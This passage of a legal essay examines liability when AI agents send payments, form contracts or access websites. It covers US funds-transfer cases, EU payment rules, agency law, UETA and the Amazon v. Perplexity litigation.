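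In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank* (2011), a federal trial court in Michigan ruled against a bank even though its security procedure was reasonable. In January 2009 an employee of Experi-Metal, a manufacturer, followed a link in a phishing email and entered his login details and security token code. Over about six and a half hours, the thief sent 93 payments worth $1,901,269, many of them abroad. The bank got back all but $561,399.

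The court had already found that the security procedure was commercially reasonable and that Comerica had followed it. The remaining question was whether Comerica had acted in good faith, which Article 4A defines as honesty and the observance of "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". The court didn't doubt the staff's honesty, but Experi-Metal had made only two wire transfers in the previous two years, and the thief had run up an overdraft of about $5 million on an account that normally held nothing. The court concluded that a bank dealing fairly would have stopped the payments sooner. It put the burden of proof on Comerica, which had offered little evidence of what fair dealing required, so Comerica had to cover the remaining loss.

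Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales, lost its case against its bank, BancorpSouth, in 2014. The bank had offered dual control, under which one user creates a payment and another approves it, but Choice Escrow declined in writing. When the company later asked about blocking foreign transfers, the bank recommended dual control again. The company refused again because it often had only one person in the office. In March 2010 a thief used malware on an employee's computer to send $440,000 to Cyprus.

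The federal appeals court held that dual control would have been reasonable for Choice Escrow despite its small staff, so the company was bound by the weaker procedure it had chosen. The court also held that the bank did not have to check each order by hand for anything unusual, and it allowed the bank to seek its legal costs from the company.

*Choice Escrow* is the most relevant of the three for companies that use agents, because they will be tempted to decline a second approval to save time. If the bank offers a reasonable second approval and the company refuses it in a signed agreement, the company will probably bear the loss from any thefts it would have stopped. *Patco* and *Experi-Metal* give a bank reason to act on strong warnings, but an agent can make unusual payments look normal. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers overnight should tell the bank what to expect and give it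 written limits, such as a list of the only accounts the agent may pay. Under Section 4A-202, whether the bank followed such instructions affects who bears the loss, but the bank cannot follow a limit that exists only in the company's own software.

### The European rule

When a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires the provider to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. The provider's record that somebody used the customer's card, login or other payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the provider alleges fraud or gross negligence by the customer, it must supply evidence.

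Article 72 protects customers better than the American rule, under which a verified order can bind a customer who never authorised it. But the directive lets providers and business customers agree not to apply the article, so the accounts-payable agent's company should check its bank contract before relying on Article 72.

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, on which the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Under that agreement, a provider would have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as the provider, if the customer reported the fraud to both the police and the provider. Article 72 continues to apply until the new regulation takes effect.

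### Actual and apparent authority

The first step of the UCC test refers to agency law, which developed around people who act for others. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take the action. This authority can be implied. For example, a manager hired to run a shop can usually order stock without asking each time.

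Under apparent authority, a principal is bound by what an agent does without permission if the principal's own words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Suppose a company tells a furniture supplier that its purchasing agent handles all orders. The company's internal limit is 50 chairs, but the agent orders 500. The supplier could probably hold the company to the order. The agent's own claim that it may order 500 chairs would not be enough, because the belief has to come from something the principal said or did.

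The limits in a token can therefore matter legally as well as technically. A supplier that received a credential with a limit of 50 chairs would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could order 500. Similarly, a company that cancels a grant of authority without telling the supplier may still be bound by the agent's next order.

These rules don't fit software exactly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. If a court treats the purchasing agent as a tool, the order for 500 chairs may be the company's own order, as if a clerk had typed the wrong number. If the court borrows the rules for human agents, it will ask what the supplier could reasonably believe. The two approaches could lead to different results when the supplier knew about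 the limit.

### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, already covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, these agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Under the official comments, courts may interpret the definition to cover future programs that learn and act autonomously.

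Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature counts as a particular person's if it was that person's act. This can be proved in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. A valid signature is therefore evidence about who acted, and the other side can dispute it with evidence of its own. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise accepts contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

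UETA gives little help to a company whose own agent makes a mistake. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. A sole trader who typed 1,000 instead of 100 while selling to the purchasing agent might therefore get out of the contract. If the agent made the mistake, the company that deployed it would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

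UETA also excludes transactions to the extent that Article 4A governs them. So when the accounts-payable agent orders goods and then pays for them, different laws determine whether the company has a contract with the supplier and whether the bank may keep the payment.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known recent ruling on AI agents concerns whether an agent may use a website with its user's permission when the website objects. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms.

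A precedent supported Amazon. Jones Day (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a platform shut out a third party whose users had willingly shared their passwords. On 9 March 2026 the trial court followed that reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, because Amazon had not authorised the access even if the customers had. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later.

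On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

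The decision depended on how the assistant worked. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's browser then communicates with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. Many agents run on their developers' servers, so this is a large exception.

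The court also stressed that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents. It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win its hacking claims, and left contract and tort claims open. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented alongside McCarthy's article, asks whether that leaves users exposed to claims.

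On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected a further attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

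A company should not read the August ruling as general permission to send agents anywhere its employees have accounts. If the accounts-payable agent downloads invoices from a supplier's website, the clerk's grant gives only the company's permission. Someone should also check whether the website's terms allow agents, and record the answer with the grant.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that the law should normally let people use an agent to access any service they are entitled to use. Agents would have to identify themselves and the person they act for, and platforms could restrict them only as far as necessary to prevent concrete harms. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, are more cautious. In their economic model, users and developers invest too little in agents if platforms can block them at will. But if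 users have an unconditional right to delegate, developers don't bear all the losses their agents cause and invest too little in safety. Zhang and Xu propose protecting only certified agents. To be certified, an agent would have to show that its user authorised it and can revoke that authority, and that others can audit its actions. The paper's simulations illustrate the model but don't estimate effects in any real market.

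### Where the law is unsettled

It is unclear who would bear the loss from the false invoice with new bank details in small print. The agent sends the payment with its own key, through the agreed security procedure. The company never wanted to pay that account, but it gave the agent the power to pay, so a court might find that the company authorised the order under the first step of the UCC test. If the court found otherwise, the company would have to show under section 4A-203 that nobody it had entrusted with payments caused the order, even indirectly. The clerk set the agent to work, which might count as an indirect cause. The section also covers anyone who "obtained access to transmitting facilities of the customer", and lawyers could argue about whether a fraudster who only sent an invoice did so. No court appears to have decided such a case.

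Consumers who give an AI agent their bank login face a similar problem. Under Regulation E, the federal rules for consumer payments, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The rule was written for relatives and carers, and it may not apply to an agent if an agent isn't a person. If courts treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, the transfer could count as the consumer's own, which may leave the consumer worse off.

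It is also unclear whose knowledge counts when an agent makes a bad deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. The losing side argued that the other party must have known the price was a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software, because the software would always do what its code specified. That approach works less well for a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that made it accept the price.

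Developers may share some of the losses. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, and a contract between a developer and a customer may shift the loss to either party. Until courts or legislatures settle these points, the company should agree in writing with its bank, its suppliers and the agent's developer on the agent's limits, who pays if it exceeds them and how to withdraw its authority. Section 4A-202 restricts how far such an agreement can change a bank's duties, so a court might not enforce a clause that makes the company responsible for every payment its agent sends.
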